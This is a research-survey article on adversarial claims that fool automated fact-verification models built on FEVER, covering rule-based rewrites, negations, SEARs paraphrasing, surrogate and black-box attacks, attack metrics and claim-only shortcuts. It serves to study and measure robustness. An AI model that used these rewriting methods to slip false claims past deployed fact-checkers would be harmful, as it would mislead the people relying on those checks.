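# Adversarial claims that fool automated claim verification models

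## How automated claim verification works and how attacks on it are measured

Automated claim verification uses a model, called a claim verifier, to label a claim as supported by written evidence, refuted by it, or not decidable from it. The usual argument for automating this work is that professional fact-checkers can spend hours or days on a single claim, according to Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*. An adversarial claim is one written or altered so that a verifier gives it the wrong label but a careful reader would not. Since 2019 researchers have produced many such claims, mostly to find out whether verifiers compare a claim with its evidence or react to cruder cues in the wording.

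Claim verification is close to natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one given sentence follows from another. But a full verification system must first search for evidence, usually in Wikipedia, so an attack can cause errors in the search as well as in the judgement.

### One claim through the pipeline

Most systems divide the work into document retrieval, sentence selection and a verdict. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple system of this kind and the dataset that most of this research uses. One claim in the dataset is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA.

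The first step is document retrieval. The 2018 system compared the claim with Wikipedia pages by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight, and kept the five closest pages. Verifying this claim requires both the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots and the page on Los Angeles County. The claim doesn't mention Los Angeles, so a search can find the county's page only by matching the words about the most populous county or by using information from the riots page.

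Sentence selection then ranks the sentences on the retrieved pages, again by word overlap in the 2018 system, and keeps five. One of these places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another describes that county as the most populous in the country. Finally, the verdict model takes the claim and the selected sentences, joined into one text, and outputs a label. The correct label is "supported", and justifying it requires both sentences about Los Angeles County.

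Later stages cannot recover evidence that an earlier stage missed. On development data, the five retrieved pages held complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that needed any, and the five selected sentences held it for 44.22%. Given the right sentences, the verdict model labelled 80.82% of claims correctly. The whole pipeline labelled 50.91% correctly on test data, and 31.87% when a correct label had to come with correct evidence. In a manual check of 961 failures, retrieval had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of cases, and the verdict model had misjudged suitable evidence in 13.84%.

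Scores rose quickly after that without much change in the design. Twenty-three teams entered the first FEVER contest in 2018, and most of them kept the three stages (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*). DeHaven and Scott (2023), in *BEVERS*, reached the best results up to that time by carefully tuning each stage of the same pipeline. Systems built on large language models often add a step at the start. In the pipeline of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model splits a complex claim into sub-claims before retrieving evidence, then writes a justification along with the verdict. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports 95.2% accuracy on FEVER for a pipeline that combines a large language model with a smaller inference model. Scores are lower on real claims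 checked against web pages. The winning system in the 2025 FEVER contest, which used such claims, scored 0.33 out of 1 on the main measure (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025).

The split between finding evidence and judging it still matters for current systems. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ran 293 claims through a fact-checker built on an open-weights language model with 9 billion parameters. With a small store of annotated evidence, one search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and in 33 of those cases the model had been given the complete evidence. When the researchers replaced the small stores with full collections (some twenty million Wikipedia passages, or archived web pages for the real-world claims), accuracy fell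 by 17 to 29 points. So a wrong answer to a reworded claim is not enough to tell which part of the system failed.

### The FEVER dataset

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote short claims, each containing one piece of information, from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing an entity or relation with a similar one or a dissimilar one, and making them more general or more specific. Only some alterations changed whether Wikipedia supported the claim. The claims average 9.4 words, counting punctuation marks as words.

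In a separate step, annotators who had not seen the source sentence gave each claim one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough info. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label, which are called the gold evidence. This evidence combines several sentences in 16.82% of cases and comes from more than one page in 12.15%, so the Rodney King claim is one of the harder ones.

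Under the guidelines, annotators had to label claims cautiously and without using their own knowledge. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships, so the claim is labelled "not enough info". An attacker who relabels a rewritten claim has to follow the same conventions, or the apparent attack is only a labelling mistake.

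Five people labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the dataset's creators checked 227 examples, they found four wrong labels. The dataset's list of evidence is incomplete. Ordinary annotators marked 72.36% of the sentences that experts with no suggested time limit marked, so a system can return good evidence that the dataset does not list.

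The balance of labels and the wording of claims both bear on the attacks. The training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 undecidable ones, although the development and test sets have equal numbers of each. In trials of the writing task, most annotators found it hard to write negations that went beyond adding "not", so the dataset's creators redesigned the interface to highlight the word. If such habits persist, they can leave shortcuts in the data, which are surface patterns that predict the label without being a reason for it.

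### What an attacker changes, and what an attacker knows

The attacks covered here change the claim but not the evidence, unlike attacks that plant false evidence for the retrieval stage to find. A label-preserving rewrite changes the claim's wording but not its correct label, while a label-changing rewrite, such as a negation or a new number, changes the correct label too. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, illustrate both with a claim that names Phillip D'Antoni as the director of the film *Bullitt*. The evidence names Peter Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer, so the claim is refuted. Reordering the claim so that D'Antoni comes first leaves it refuted, while negating it makes it supported. The original evidence is enough to label both rewrites, so nobody has to search for more.

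A verifier is too sensitive to wording if it changes its answer after a label-preserving rewrite, and not sensitive enough to meaning if it keeps its answer after a negation.

Attackers differ in what they know about their target. Some know only the training data, so they look for sentence patterns that are common in it and rewrite claims into forms that are rare. Others have black-box access, meaning they can submit claims and see the results but cannot look inside the model. In FEVER 2.0, a 2019 contest in which teams attacked one another's verifiers, attackers could submit 50 claims twice a day and got back the scores of eight systems, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. More queries can produce better attacks but take longer. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*,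 Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tested a method that learns rewriting rules from a model's errors. It took about a day with 1,000 claims and more than two months with 9,999, but the longer run produced stronger rules.

An attacker without access to the target can practise on a stand-in, called a surrogate model. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) develops claims against a search-enabled language model, then tries them on other fact-checkers. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal weights and can calculate which change of wording would push the output furthest towards a chosen label. Most published claim attacks are black-box, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey that covers 38 of them. Black-box access seems the more realistic assumption for somebody trying to get a false claim past a deployed system, though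 white-box attacks are better suited to showing what a model has learned.

A rewritten claim can cause errors in either the search for evidence or the verdict. If it replaces a name with a vague description, the search may miss the right page, leaving the verdict model without useful evidence. Even when the search succeeds, the verdict model may misjudge the evidence. The standard way to separate these errors is to give the verdict model the gold evidence directly, so that any remaining errors come from the verdict model. When Thorne and colleagues did this with two verdict models and a set of rule-based rewrites, accuracy still fell by about 20 points for one model and 23 for the other.

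### Scoring the system and scoring the attack

The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a system gives both the right label and a complete set of correct evidence. Write $y_i$ for the correct label of claim $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the predicted one, $\mathbf{E}_i$ for the collection of gold evidence sets and $\hat{E}_i$ for the sentences the system returns. With NEI for "not enough info", the score over $N$ claims is

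$$\text{FEVER} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i \ \text{and}\ \left(y_i = \text{NEI}\ \text{or some}\ E \in \mathbf{E}_i\ \text{lies wholly within}\ \hat{E}_i\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A claim may have several gold sets, and one is enough. For the claim that the actress Lily James has been on TV, a system can return a single sentence about her start in a British television series. It can also return a pair, one sentence giving her role in *Downton Abbey* and one identifying *Downton Abbey* as a television drama. Half of the pair earns nothing.

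The best system in the 2018 contest had a FEVER score of 64.21% and a label accuracy of 68.21%. The gap can be far wider under attack. On one group of only nine paraphrased claims in FEVER 2.0, the eight systems gave the right label 43% of the time on average but had a FEVER score of zero, because none ever gave both the right label and the right evidence. A joint score can also change for reasons that have little to do with how well a system judges claims. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, changed the source of evidence for four trained verifiers on FEVEROUS, a related dataset that includes tables. The joint score rose by 9.61 points and label accuracy by only 1.96.

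The exemption for "not enough info" can make a verifier seem more robust than it is if it defaults to that answer when a claim looks unfamiliar. On a balanced test set, a system that gave this answer to every claim would get a FEVER score of 33.33%, higher than the 27.45% scored by the organisers' own baseline in 2018.

Attack success rate takes a narrower view. It is the share of claims, correctly judged before the attack, that the verifier misjudges after it:

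$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[V(C'_i, E_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

Here $V$ is the verifier, $C'_i$ the rewritten claim, $E_i$ the evidence and $y_i$ the correct label, and $N$ counts only the claims that $V$ judged correctly before the attack. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for label-preserving rewrites of refuted claims. Its two verifiers initially judged 375 and 331 of the same 400 claims correctly, so 100 successful attacks would give rates of 27% and 30% respectively. The rate is also larger than the loss of accuracy in percentage points. In the *DECEIVE-AFC* experiment, the surrogate model's accuracy fell by 33.1 points, from 90.5% to 57.4%, and dividing that loss by 90.5% gives the reported success rate of 36.6%.

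Potency is a measure for an attacker facing many systems at once. For an attacker $a$ and a set of systems $S$,

$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(1 - f_{s,a}\right)$$

where $f_{s,a}$ is the FEVER score of system $s$ on the attacker's claims and $c_a$ is the share of those claims that are valid. A valid claim is grammatical, has the right label and meets the dataset's guidelines. The average without the factor $c_a$ is the raw potency. In FEVER 2.0 the winning attackers came from a Samsung team, and Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019) give their figures in *TMLab*. The organisers accepted 84.81% of the team's test claims, mostly rejecting the others for grammatical errors, and the systems failed on 78.80% on average. The potency is $0.8481 \times 0.7880 = 0.6683$, or 66.83%.

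Resilience turns the measure around and describes a system $s$ facing a set of attackers $A$:

$$\text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} c_a\, f_{s,a}}{\sum_{a \in A} c_a}$$

It is an average of the system's FEVER scores, weighted by the percentage of each attacker's claims that are valid. An attacker with 89.5% valid claims has more than two and a half times the weight of one with 34%.

### Why validity enters the score

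An attacker could make every verifier "fail" by submitting gibberish or true claims labeled "refuted", but nobody would learn anything about the systems from these failures.

Real attacks can produce invalid claims without anyone intending it. Thorne and colleagues compared hand-written rules with an automatic method that swapped in synonyms and then translated the claim into another language and back. Before accounting for validity, the automatic method had slightly higher potency, at 65.64% against 63.16% for the rules. But annotators judged only 34% of its claims valid, against 89.5% for the rules. The method chose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, and sometimes replaced a name with a pronoun, so that the claim no longer identified anyone. With validity included, its potency dropped to 22.32% and that of the rules to 56.53%. Thorne later repeated the comparison with one newer system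 and the four best from the 2018 contest, and found that 33.3% of the automatic method's claims were valid.

The comparison also included unaltered test claims, which had a potency of 43.46% because the systems of the time failed on many ordinary claims. A potency of 56.53% is therefore best compared with that figure rather than with zero. The automatic paraphrases, at 22.32%, were less effective than the unaltered claims. Attack success rate avoids this problem by starting from claims the system had judged correctly. Its basic form doesn't check validity, but Cen and colleagues add a check.

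Potency can still overstate how well a sloppy attack works. Thorne and Vlachos first defined the failure rate over accepted claims only, so multiplying it by the acceptance rate gives exactly the share of submitted claims that are valid and fool a system. The later comparison instead measured failures over all of an attacker's claims and estimated validity from a sample of about 100. The product is then correct only if systems fail equally often on valid and invalid claims. They probably fail more often on invalid ones, because a sensible answer to a mislabelled claim counts as an error, and this would make the product too high.

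Researchers can use these measures to study why rewrites that would not mislead a careful reader mislead a verifier. They can also test whether training on such rewrites makes a verifier robust or only removes errors on the kinds of rewrite in the training data.

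## Rewriting and negating claims by rule

The first attacks on FEVER systems used hand-written rules. Thorne and Vlachos suspected that annotators had reused a few sentence patterns across thousands of claims, and that verifiers trained on those claims would perform poorly on other phrasings. To find the patterns, they counted pairs of adjacent words in the training claims. "Is a", "was born", "directed by", "starred in" and "an American" were among the most frequent. Thorne later published counts in which "is a" occurs 14,254 times, "was born" 3,173 times and "is not" only 1,466 times.

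### From a frequent phrase to a new claim

Each rule uses a regular expression, a search pattern for text, to find a frequent phrase such as "is a" and capture the words on either side of it. A template then puts the captured words into a new sentence. This works well on FEVER's short, single-fact claims, because the subject usually comes before "is a" and the property after it.

Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rules. Of these, 23 rephrase the claim and preserve its label. Another 19 are simple negations, which negate the verb and sometimes add a word such as "definitely". The remaining 23 are complex negations, which both rephrase and negate the claim.

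The false claim about *Bullitt* reads "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The "is a" pattern captures "Bullitt" and "movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", and one rule of each kind then gives the following results:

- **Label-preserving:** "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt." The evidence still names Peter Yates as the director, so the label stays "refuted".
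- **Simple negation:** "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni." The evidence that contradicted the original now backs the claim, so the label becomes "supported".
- **Complex negation:** "There is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt." The label is again "supported".

The last label seems fair because FEVER's labels depend on what a reader could reasonably assume from the evidence, even though evidence about one film can't strictly rule out a second film with the same name.

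The researchers negated only supported and refuted claims, because negating undecidable claims would have meant searching for evidence again. The correct label for a negated claim is therefore either supported or refuted, while the label-preserving rewrites also include undecidable claims.

Some of the templates are not true negations. One turns "was born in" into "was never born". If the original claim is supported, the evidence shows that the person was born, so the new claim is refuted. But if the original was refuted because it named the wrong town, the new claim is still refuted. Thorne's published list therefore applies this template only to supported claims. The same list has a template that changes "an American" to "a Canadian" in supported claims and treats the result as refuted. This is hard to reconcile with FEVER's cautious convention on nationality, as in the Shakira example.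 A verifier that outputs "not enough info" for such a claim may well be correct.

### What the rules did to six systems

Thorne and Vlachos attacked the four best systems from the 2018 contest, named UNC, UCL, Athene and Papelo after their teams, and two baselines. Both baselines search for evidence using TF-IDF. For the verdict, one uses decomposable attention, which aligns words in the claim with words in the evidence, and the other uses ESIM, which reads both texts with a recurrent neural network.

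The patterns matched 2,708 development claims, from which the rules generated 29,495 new ones. Only 15% of these were undecidable, so the researchers discarded claims at random until the three labels were balanced. The table gives label accuracy and evidence recall (the share of gold evidence that a system finds) on the matching claims before and after the rules changed them.

| System | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Loss (points) | Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) |
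|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF + decomposable attention | 50.50 | 39.18 | 11.32 | 39.07 | 35.30 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 51.30 | 39.89 | 11.41 | 39.07 | 35.30 |
| Papelo | 74.75 | 55.73 | 19.02 | 68.72 | 48.49 |
| UNC | 71.23 | 49.18 | 22.05 | 75.63 | 69.74 |
| UCL | 76.97 | 53.78 | 23.19 | 84.86 | 79.62 |
| Athene | 67.96 | 38.80 | 29.16 | 88.94 | 86.66 |

The baselines' small losses make them look more robust than they are, since they were right only about half the time to begin with. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and both baselines and Athene ended within seven points of that. When Thorne and colleagues repeated the test on other FEVER claims with a slightly smaller set of 61 rules, the losses ranged from 9.05 to 30.72 points, and Athene again did worst.

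Most of the loss came from the verdict stage. Recall fell by less than six points for every system except Papelo, because the rules mainly add common words and change the word order, which has little effect on keyword search. With gold evidence, the two baseline verdict models each lost about 20 points, compared with 11 in the full pipeline, where poor retrieval had already caused many errors before the attack. These figures don't divide the losses exactly between the two stages, because missing an evidence sentence doesn't always change the verdict.

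Papelo's recall fell by 20 points because its sentence classifier rejected good evidence when a claim was unfamiliar. The classifier judged whether each sentence supported or refuted the claim, and Papelo discarded any sentence labelled "not enough info". The drop was therefore less a search problem than a failure to relate the claim to the evidence, which is the same kind of failure that other systems had at the verdict stage.

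Papelo then labeled most of the altered claims "not enough info", a label for which the FEVER score requires no evidence. This is partly why Papelo had the highest resilience in the comparison by Thorne and colleagues, at 58.66%. UNC had 51.09%, although it had come first in the contest and Papelo fourth. Athene found good evidence but labeled most of the claims "supported".

These default answers distort any comparison between kinds of rule. Papelo lost 15 points of accuracy on label-preserving rewrites and 39 on complex negations, where "not enough info" is never correct. Athene instead lost more on label-preserving rewrites (28 points) than on simple negations (15 points).

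### Hand-written rules compared with automatic attacks

Writing rules by hand takes knowledge of the dataset, so Thorne and colleagues compared handwritten rules with two automatic methods. One, from *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), produces rules called SEARs. It paraphrases sentences by translating them into other languages and back, then keeps the paraphrases that change the model's answer but are automatically estimated to preserve the meaning. From these it derives general replacement rules, such as "movie" to "film", and selects a small set that causes many errors with little duplication.

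The automatic estimate of meaning can be wrong. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked experts to review 20 rules for each of two tasks, the experts accepted about 17 on average for classifying film reviews, but only about 9 for answering questions about images.

Thorne and colleagues derived two sets of SEARs from the errors of UNC's system, one using 1,000 claims and the other 9,999, and took a third set from a film-review classifier. The other automatic method was the synonym-and-translation paraphraser described earlier, which takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet.

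| Attack | Raw potency (%) | Valid claims (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| Unaltered claims | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| SEARs, 9,999 claims | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| SEARs, 1,000 claims | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
| SEARs, film reviews | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
| Synonyms and translation | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

The strongest SEARs had a raw potency 13 points higher than unaltered claims, but 7 points lower after correction for validity. They often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted "only", which can make a claim nonsensical or change its correct label.

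The hand-written rules went wrong less often, mostly when a pattern matched a sentence its author hadn't foreseen. One rule turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". In the earlier experiment, Thorne and Vlachos checked 300 claims and rejected 30, 21 of which referred to a person as "it".

The hand-written rules also transferred better between systems. Against UNC, whose errors had produced the strongest SEARs, the two methods were about equal, with FEVER scores of 47.85% under SEARs and 48.85% under the hand-written rules. Against Athene, the score was 46.75% under SEARs but 31.53% under the hand-written rules. This is probably because the hand-written rules target patterns in the FEVER training claims, which all the systems had learned from, whereas SEARs target one model's mistakes. Invalid claims probably make SEARs look stronger than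 they are, so the real gap may be wider.

Thorne's later experiments suggest that the paraphrases failed more because of the synonyms than the translation. When claims were translated into another language and back without synonyms, 79.4% were valid and their potency was 36.76%, slightly above the 33.78% for unaltered claims in that test.

### What failure on negated claims shows

With gold evidence, both models lost the most points on negated claims. The decomposable attention model lost 12 points on label-preserving rewrites, 32 on simple negations and 40 on complex ones. ESIM lost 16, 31 and 33 points respectively. Thorne and Vlachos suggested that the models might depend on word overlap, since adding "not" to a claim barely changes how many words it shares with the evidence.

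But a model that ignored negation would have scored far lower. Decomposable attention had correctly labelled 89% of the original claims from which the simple negations were made. If it had ignored the "not", it would have given the negated versions of those claims the same labels, which would now be wrong, and scored at most about 11%. It scored 57%, and ESIM scored 58%.

A model could still get such scores by answering "refuted" whenever a claim contains a negation. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the FEVER training data go with the label "refuted". A model that always followed this rule would be right about every negated claim whose original was supported and wrong about every one whose original was refuted, including the one about *Bullitt*. It would score 50% on an even mixture. The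 two models scored between 49% and 58% on negated claims, but these figures combine both kinds of claim, so they can't show whether the models follow this rule or have a real but patchy grasp of negation.

Unfamiliar wording is another possible cause. Label-preserving rewrites add no negation, yet they lower the scores of UNC and UCL by about 21 points each. Simple negations lower them only slightly more, by 22 and 26 points respectively. Some templates also produce very odd English, such as saying that a person "was never born" or giving the "approximate time" at which someone "started living". The annotators who checked validity looked at grammar and labels, and an odd sentence can be grammatical and correctly labeled.

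Thorne and Vlachos raise this objection to *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), which appends phrases such as "and true is true" to test sentences. The objection also applies to some of their own templates.

Odd wording probably doesn't fully explain the models' errors, though. A simple negation often changes a claim less than a rephrasing does, yet with gold evidence it lowered the two baseline models' scores by two to three times as many points. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of claims have different sets of labels. The models' training data contained the words "is not a", but seldom in claims that the evidence supported.

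The extra difficulty of negation also depended on the system. Thorne reran the experiment with 103 rules and a newer pipeline built on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. The new pipeline's FEVER score was 60.47% on label-preserving rewrites, 65.41% on simple negations and 63.99% on complex ones, so negated claims were no longer harder. Across all the rules, RoBERTa's accuracy still fell by 19.55 points when it had gold evidence. Better pretraining seems to have helped more with negation than with unfamiliar phrasing.

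A model that gives a wrong answer to a negated sentence may still have the means to process it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found language models whose internal components handled negation correctly while their outputs were wrong.

A more direct test is to train a model on a few examples of the attack and see whether it recovers, as Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. If a little extra training closes the gap between performance on ordinary and adversarial examples without harming ordinary performance, the original training data probably lacked variety. If the gap stays, the weakness more likely lies in the model. They tested ESIM and decomposable attention, the two designs used in the FEVER baselines, but trained them on a different inference dataset. On a negation test, ESIM needed only 100 examples to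 close over 90% of the gap. But that test just appends "and false is not true" to each sentence, so a model can recover by learning to ignore the ending.

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) used more natural sentences in which negation affects the answer. For example, falling off a horse does not imply falling off a racehorse, but not falling off a horse does imply not falling off a racehorse. The paper tested DeBERTa, another pretrained model, after it had been trained on three inference datasets, one of them made from FEVER. The model scored 82% on sentences without negation, 86% when one negation made no difference to the answer, and 5% when a single negation changed the answer.

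So a model trained partly on FEVER data can fail badly on negation even in ordinary English. But after further training on examples from ScoNe and an earlier dataset, MoNLI, DeBERTa scored 100% in every condition, even though the key nouns in the test sentences had not appeared in that extra training. A gap in the training data therefore explains the failure better than an inability to learn negation.

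Recovery can also be shallow. When the extra examples came only from MoNLI, where at most one negation affects the answer, DeBERTa also reached 100% on single negations that changed the answer. But its accuracy on sentences where two negations cancel out fell from 91% to 9%. It had apparently learned that a negation reverses the answer, but not that a second one reverses it back.

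## Verdicts guessed from the wording of the claim alone

A model that answers "refuted" whenever a claim contains a negation doesn't use evidence. To test how well such rules could work on FEVER, Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on claims and labels without any evidence. It scored 61.7% on the balanced development set, compared with the roughly 33.3% expected if the wording held no clues to the label and the model had no outside knowledge.

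Decomposable attention scored 52.1% even with evidence. NSMN, the verdict model in UNC's system, scored 69.7%, only eight points above the claim-only model. That gap probably makes evidence look less useful than it is, because NSMN seems to have used whatever its search had found. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained RoBERTa with and without evidence, using the annotated sentences as evidence for supported and refuted claims. It scored 88.93% with evidence and 61.50% without, so the claims alone accounted for about half of the improvement over guessing. With the undecidable claims left out, the scores were 92.24% and 79.09%, and the claims alone accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement.

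BERT's accuracy may come partly from facts it learned from Wikipedia during pretraining. Schuster and colleagues therefore also trained an older claim-only classifier, InferSent, which scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% when it started from random ones. The second version learned only from the FEVER training claims. FEVER's creators had put all the claims from any one Wikipedia page into the same split, so memorising facts about the same subjects wouldn't have helped it much. Most of what it learned must have been about wording.

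### How a phrase gives away the label

The obvious way to find giveaway phrases is to calculate $p(l \mid w)$, the share of a phrase $w$'s occurrences that fall in claims with label $l$. But a phrase that occurs twice, both times in refuted claims, gets a perfect score although it hardly helps a model. Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of words by local mutual information (LMI) instead, which also takes frequency into account:

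$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $p(w,l)$ is the number of times the phrase occurs in claims with label $l$, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases in the dataset, and $p(l)$ is the share of all phrase occurrences that are in claims with label $l$. The logarithm is zero if claims with that label contain the same share of the phrase's own occurrences.

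Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 word pairs, 2,000 of them in refuted claims, so $p(l)$ is 0.2. "Did not" occurs 20 times, 16 of them in refuted claims, so its $p(l \mid w)$ is 0.8 and its LMI is $0.0016 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.0022$. A rare pair that occurs twice, both times in refuted claims, has a higher $p(l \mid w)$ of 1 but a lower LMI of $0.0002 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.0003$. "Is a" occurs 200 times, 40 of them in refuted claims, so its $p(l \mid w)$ equals $p(l)$ and its LMI is zero.

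In the real training data, "did not" is the word pair most strongly linked to the refuted label. 83% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, although only about 20% of training claims are refuted. "Yet to", "refused to", "failed to", "unable to" and "only ever" also rank high, with 86% to 90% of their occurrences in refuted claims. These links carry over to the development data, where the share for "did not" rises to 90%, partly because refuted claims are more common there. The top pairs for "not enough info" are less useful to a model, since they include names such as Wyatt Earp and Will Ferrell that don't occur in the development claims. Schuster and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 strongest pairs for each label could reveal the label of 34.3% of refuted development claims, 32.8% of supported ones and 16.2% of those labelled "not enough info".

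Negation is linked to the refuted label because annotators wrote claims by altering statements from Wikipedia, and negating a true statement usually makes it false. To write a supported claim that contains a negation, an annotator has to do something less natural, such as deny a false statement. The annotation interface highlighted "not", which may have led annotators to use phrases like "refused to" and "failed to" that negate a statement without that word. If so, the highlighting added new giveaways while "not" remained one.

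### A test set that makes the wording useless

Schuster and colleagues then built a symmetric test set, in which a claim's wording carries no information about its label. For each FEVER claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and evidence pair that has the same label but is about a contrary fact. Swapping the evidence between the two claims gives two more pairs with the opposite label.

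One original claim denies that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers, and the evidence refutes it. The full set of four looks like this, with the evidence slightly shortened:

| Claim | Evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Refuted | FEVER |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He played only for the Giants. | Refuted | Newly written |
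| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He played only for the Giants. | Supported | Evidence swapped |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Supported | Evidence swapped |

Each claim occurs once with each label. A model that answers "refuted" when the claim contains "did not" and "supported" otherwise gets the first and last rows right and the middle two wrong. No rule based only on the claim can be right more than once per claim, so none can score above 50%. The same limit applies to rules based only on the evidence.

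The researchers did this for 99 supported and 140 refuted claims, which gave 956 pairs. They left out the "not enough info" label because pairs with that label are easy to produce. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases.

The next table compares accuracy on supported and refuted claims from the ordinary development set with accuracy on the three new pairs in each set of four.

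| Model | FEVER development set (%) | New pairs (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 24.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 27.9 |

BERT's result seems to hold across training runs. In five further runs, whose results Schuster, Shah and colleagues published alongside the data, the model averaged 57.46% on the new pairs and 85.85% on the development set.

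Falls this large are strong evidence that the models had been relying on the claim's wording, because that wording doesn't help predict the label in the new pairs. Reweighting the training data so that the phrases no longer predicted the label raised ESIM's and BERT's scores on the new pairs by more than three points, which suggests that the phrases caused at least part of the fall.

But the models were not using the wording alone. NSMN's score of 58.7% on the new pairs is close to guessing, but a model that looked only at the claims and matched NSMN's record on the original pairs could have scored at most 33.3%. The researchers had picked original pairs that NSMN judged correctly. A claim-only model would give the original claim the same answer when the evidence was swapped, which would now be wrong, and it could be right about only one of the two pairs containing the new claim. Counting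 the originals as correct, NSMN was right about 69% of the 956 pairs, which is possible only if it gave the right answer with both pieces of evidence for at least 38% of the claims.

Some of the fall may also have causes other than shortcuts. The invented evidence can be clumsy, such as a sentence saying that Aristotle "missed the opportunity" to join Plato's Academy. It often differs from the original evidence by only a word or two, so the new pairs may require closer reading than ordinary FEVER claims. A pretrained model may also have learned facts that contradict the invented evidence. Liu and colleagues class the symmetric set as an attack on claim-evidence pairs rather than on claims. Only one of the three new pairs changes the claim alone, by pairing the new claim with the original evidence, and the published scores don't separate it from the other two.

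### The same test in Chinese

In *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?*, Zhang, Guo and Vlachos (2024) repeated the experiment on CHEF, a Chinese dataset of real-world claims with human-annotated evidence. They had GPT-4 write the contrary claims and evidence for 250 original pairs, making 1,000 pairs in all. Two native speakers checked a sample and agreed with the labels in 89% of cases.

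In CHEF, a claim's topic often gave away its label, though negation did not. Words such as "virus" and "vaccine" were more common in refuted claims, while supported claims contained 92% of the occurrences of "Ministry of Foreign Affairs" and 84% of those of "movie". The researchers suggest that Chinese fact-checkers concentrate on everyday matters such as health and avoid criticism on politics and economics, partly because of government regulation. The choice of which real claims to check can therefore create shortcuts even when annotators don't invent the claims.

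| Model | Original 250 pairs (%) | New 750 pairs (%) | All 1,000 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese DeBERTa | 86.69 | 57.84 | 65.01 |
| Multilingual DeBERTa | 82.45 | 53.27 | 60.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.00 | 53.73 | 60.30 |
| Attention-based | 78.96 | 39.98 | 51.01 |
| Graph-based | 79.55 | 39.61 | 49.59 |
| BERT | 76.35 | 38.56 | 49.06 |

The best model, Chinese DeBERTa, lost almost 29 points. The models in the last three rows judged more than three quarters of the original pairs correctly but only about half of the full set, as one would expect from a model that reads just one of the two texts. That text could also be the evidence. In one CHEF example, the evidence reports that a man admitted inventing a story, which would be enough to reveal the label without the claim.

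GPT-3.5 also lost 26 points, even though Zhang and colleagues gave it only five examples in the prompt and did not train it on CHEF, so it had little chance to learn which topics go with which label. Its loss may be due to prior knowledge, wrong labels, or the difficulty of the new pairs, many of which differ from the originals by one or two characters or by a number. These factors would also lower DeBERTa's score, so its 29-point loss probably overestimates how much it relied on topic words. After further training on 800 of the adversarial examples, DeBERTa's gap shrank by 53%, while BERT's hardly changed.

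### Claim-only results on newer datasets

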